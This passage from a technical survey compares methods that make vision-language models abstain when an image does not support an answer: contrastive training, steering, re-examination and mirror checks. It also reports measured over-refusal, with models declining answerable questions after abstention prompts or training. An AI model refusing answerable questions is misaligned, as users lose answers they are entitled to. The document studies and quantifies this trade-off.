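Ahmed and colleagues call their training method TIDE. Its first stage adjusts only the component that passes image features to the language model. For each question, the method compares the right image with four wrong ones and computes s, the similarity between the question and each image. The penalty is

−log [ e^(s₀ / 0.2) / (e^(s₀ / 0.2) + … + e^(s₄ / 0.2)) ]

where s₀ belongs to the right image. A component that gives all five images the same similarity gets a penalty of log 5, and it can do better only by distinguishing them.

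The second stage trains a small set of weights added to the language model. It pairs each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. For a question about a chest X-ray, the wrong image from the same field might be another patient's X-ray. The model must answer when it sees the right image and decline otherwise.

With both stages, error rates across ten models fell from between 45 and 88 percent to between 3 and 18 percent. The remaining errors mostly involved images that resembled the right one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the results were:

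| Image | Error rate before, % | Error rate after, % |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 74 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, from another field | 24 | 4 |
| Wrong, from the same field | 38 | 24 |

The second stage seems to account for most of the improvement. The first stage alone raised Qwen's error rate from 45 to 73 percent, and in one comparison the second stage alone did as well as both together. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a contrast between images can rule out a model that ignores them, but the proof applies to a different formula from the one above. Training with the formula in the proof left the error rate near its original level.

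*HumblePRM* (2026) offers separate evidence that rewards matter. On questions about ambiguous images, rewarding a model's individual reasoning steps raised the share it declined to answer for lack of visual evidence from 49 to 62 percent. Rewarding only the final answer left that share nearly unchanged, at 48 percent. When the images were clear, the two kinds of reward helped about equally.

### Turning an internal signal into a decision

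If a model's internal values already signal that a question is unanswerable, developers can try to connect that signal to the answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* trains a model to begin each response with A (answerable) or U (unanswerable). A small classifier reads the model's internal values, and the method averages the classifier's probability of A with the model's own. Further training makes the rest of the response follow the chosen letter. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose from 57 to 86 percent on the study's own questions, but only from 51 to 55 percent on UNK-VQA and from 53 to 57 percent on TUBench. Much of the improvement was evidently specific to the study's own questions.

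Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, left the model's weights alone and changed its internal values as it read the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites those values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model multiple-choice questions about images, some unanswerable, with "Unanswerable" among the options.
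2. Keep the cases it handled correctly, and find the features that were most active when it abstained and when it answered.
3. On a new question, strengthen the top three abstention features and weaken the top three answering features.
4. Scale the change by how active the abstention features already are, so that clearly answerable questions change less.

In symbols, the method replaces the internal values h with

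h + g × α × (v_A − v_C)

where v_A and v_C are the combined directions for abstaining and answering, α sets the strength, and g is the scaling factor between 0 and 1.

Steering LLaVA-1.6 with sparse autoencoder features raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA from 33 to 50 percent, but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5 to 31.5 percent. The harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, rose from 35.2 to 38.7. Steering without the sparse autoencoder reached 38.2, so the features added little.

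How well the method works also depends on why a question is unanswerable. It helped when the question didn't fit the image. When the question was unanswerable only because the options left out the correct answer, rejecting low-confidence answers worked better.

### Looking again before asserting

For details that are small or hard to make out, a model can sometimes look more closely. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, built a filter that receives a claim such as "there is a dog" and decides whether to assert it. The score is

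log-probability of the claim with the image − log-probability of the claim with a black image

averaged per word or word piece. A claim that the image supports should become much less probable without it. The filter asserts claims above a cut-off, which the researchers choose so that few of the asserted claims are false.

With LLaVA-1.5, keeping false claims to 5 percent of those asserted meant discarding about two thirds of the true claims. The filter asserted only 18 percent of all claims, although half were true.

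Xu and colleagues therefore had the model check five enlarged sections of the image whenever a score is borderline, with the filter keeping the highest score. A small dog may be much easier to recognise in one of these sections. But some false claims also score higher when they get five more chances. With the old cut-off, the share of false claims exceeded the limit in all 300 trials, so the filter needs a new cut-off based on the new scores.

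The next table shows the share of claims that the filter could assert with a statistical guarantee. These figures are lower than the 18 percent above because the guarantee requires a safety margin.

| Limit on false claims, % | Asserted without a second look, % | Asserted with a second look, % |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 6 |
| 10 | 23 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 42 |

The second look helped at the looser limits but not at 5 percent. The drop at 5 percent comes from the larger safety margin required when choosing among more possible rules, not from the extra looks. With the same margin, the version without a second look asserted only 4 percent.

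### Checking left and right with a mirror

Measuring how much less probable a claim becomes when the image is removed doesn't help with claims about position. If a photograph shows a kettle and a toaster, replacing it with a black image makes "the kettle is left of the toaster" and "the kettle is right of the toaster" less probable by about the same amount. On 996 such claims, the check had an AUC of only 0.57.

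Xu and colleagues compared the photograph with its mirror image instead:

log-probability with the original − log-probability with the mirror image

The score should be positive if the kettle is on the left, because mirroring makes the claim false, and negative if it is on the right, because mirroring makes the claim true. Mirroring raised the AUC to 0.77. Turning photographs upside down to check "above" and "below" did no better than chance (0.50), probably because upside-down scenes are rare in training data.

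The mirror check could in principle also identify unsupported claims. If the toaster is outside the frame, mirroring the photograph changes nothing relevant, so the score should be near zero. Xu and colleagues tested only true and false claims, so it is unclear whether a model's scores would follow this pattern.

### The price in unanswered questions

The easiest remedy to apply is a prompt that tells the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. In TRAPSBench, the drawbacks of this prompt varied greatly between models.

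| Model | Abstains on unanswerable cases, % | Abstains on answerable cases, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 → 83 | 1.5 → 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10 → 57 | 0.6 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28 → 39 | 1.1 → 9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 → 76 | 3 → 26 |

This trade-off works very well for the two stronger models, but not for LLaVA-1.6. In experiments by Hasanov and colleagues, a similar prompt raised LLaVA-1.6's abstention rate on unanswerable questions to 94 percent but cut its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5 to 6 percent.

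Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Feature steering gained 17.1 points on unanswerable questions and lost 6.0 on answerable ones. If a correct abstention is worth as much as a correct answer, the gain exceeds the loss only when more than 6.0 / (6.0 + 17.1), or 26 percent, of questions are unanswerable. In a typical benchmark, half the questions are unanswerable, but people asking about their own photographs may ask far fewer. If a wrong answer could do serious harm, steering would be worthwhile even with a much lower share of unanswerable questions.

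With TIDE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined to answer questions about suitable images 15 percent of the time on average, up from 3 percent, and individual training runs ranged from 4 to 25 percent. One run with InternVL3 reached 44 percent. Qwen's accuracy stayed about the same because the extra training also improved its answers, which offset the loss from declining. In a separate comparison, a copy trained only on suitable images got 56 percent right, and one trained on all four kinds of image got 52 percent.

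Some of these refusals are avoidable. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted one copy of Qwen after training to make it slightly less likely to refuse. Its refusal rate on suitable images fell from 29 to 10 percent, while its error rate on unsuitable ones rose only from 6 to 10 percent. In ClueProbe, training on hedged guesses also avoided most of the refusals that training on abstention alone had caused.

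### Remedies tested on claims and on questions

For most of these remedies, the only evidence comes from questions that an image can't answer. Few studies tested whether a remedy stops a model from accepting an unsupported claim that someone supplies.

| Remedy | What the tests used | Tested on supplied unsupported claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows abstaining | Suggested answers in ClueProbe; unanswerable questions | Yes, with mixed results |
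| Training on hedged guesses | Suggested answers in ClueProbe | Yes; fewer flat statements but more agreement overall |
| Training on black and wrong images | Questions with unsuitable images | No |
| Choosing to answer or abstain first | Unanswerable questions | No |
| Steering sparse features | Unanswerable multiple-choice questions | No |
| Rewarding reasoning steps | Questions about ambiguous images | No |
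| Looking again and the mirror check | True and false claims | No, only contradicted ones |

A model that does well on questions may not do well on claims, because suggesting an answer made some models in ClueProbe abstain more often and others less often.

A remedy could widen the asymmetry while reducing errors. Enlarging part of an image can reveal that a claim about a small object is false, but it can't show who bought the kettle in the picture. If enlargement cut a model's acceptance of contradicted claims from 20 to 5 percent and left its acceptance of unsupported claims at 60 percent, the model would make fewer mistakes, but the gap between the two rates would grow from 40 to 55 points.
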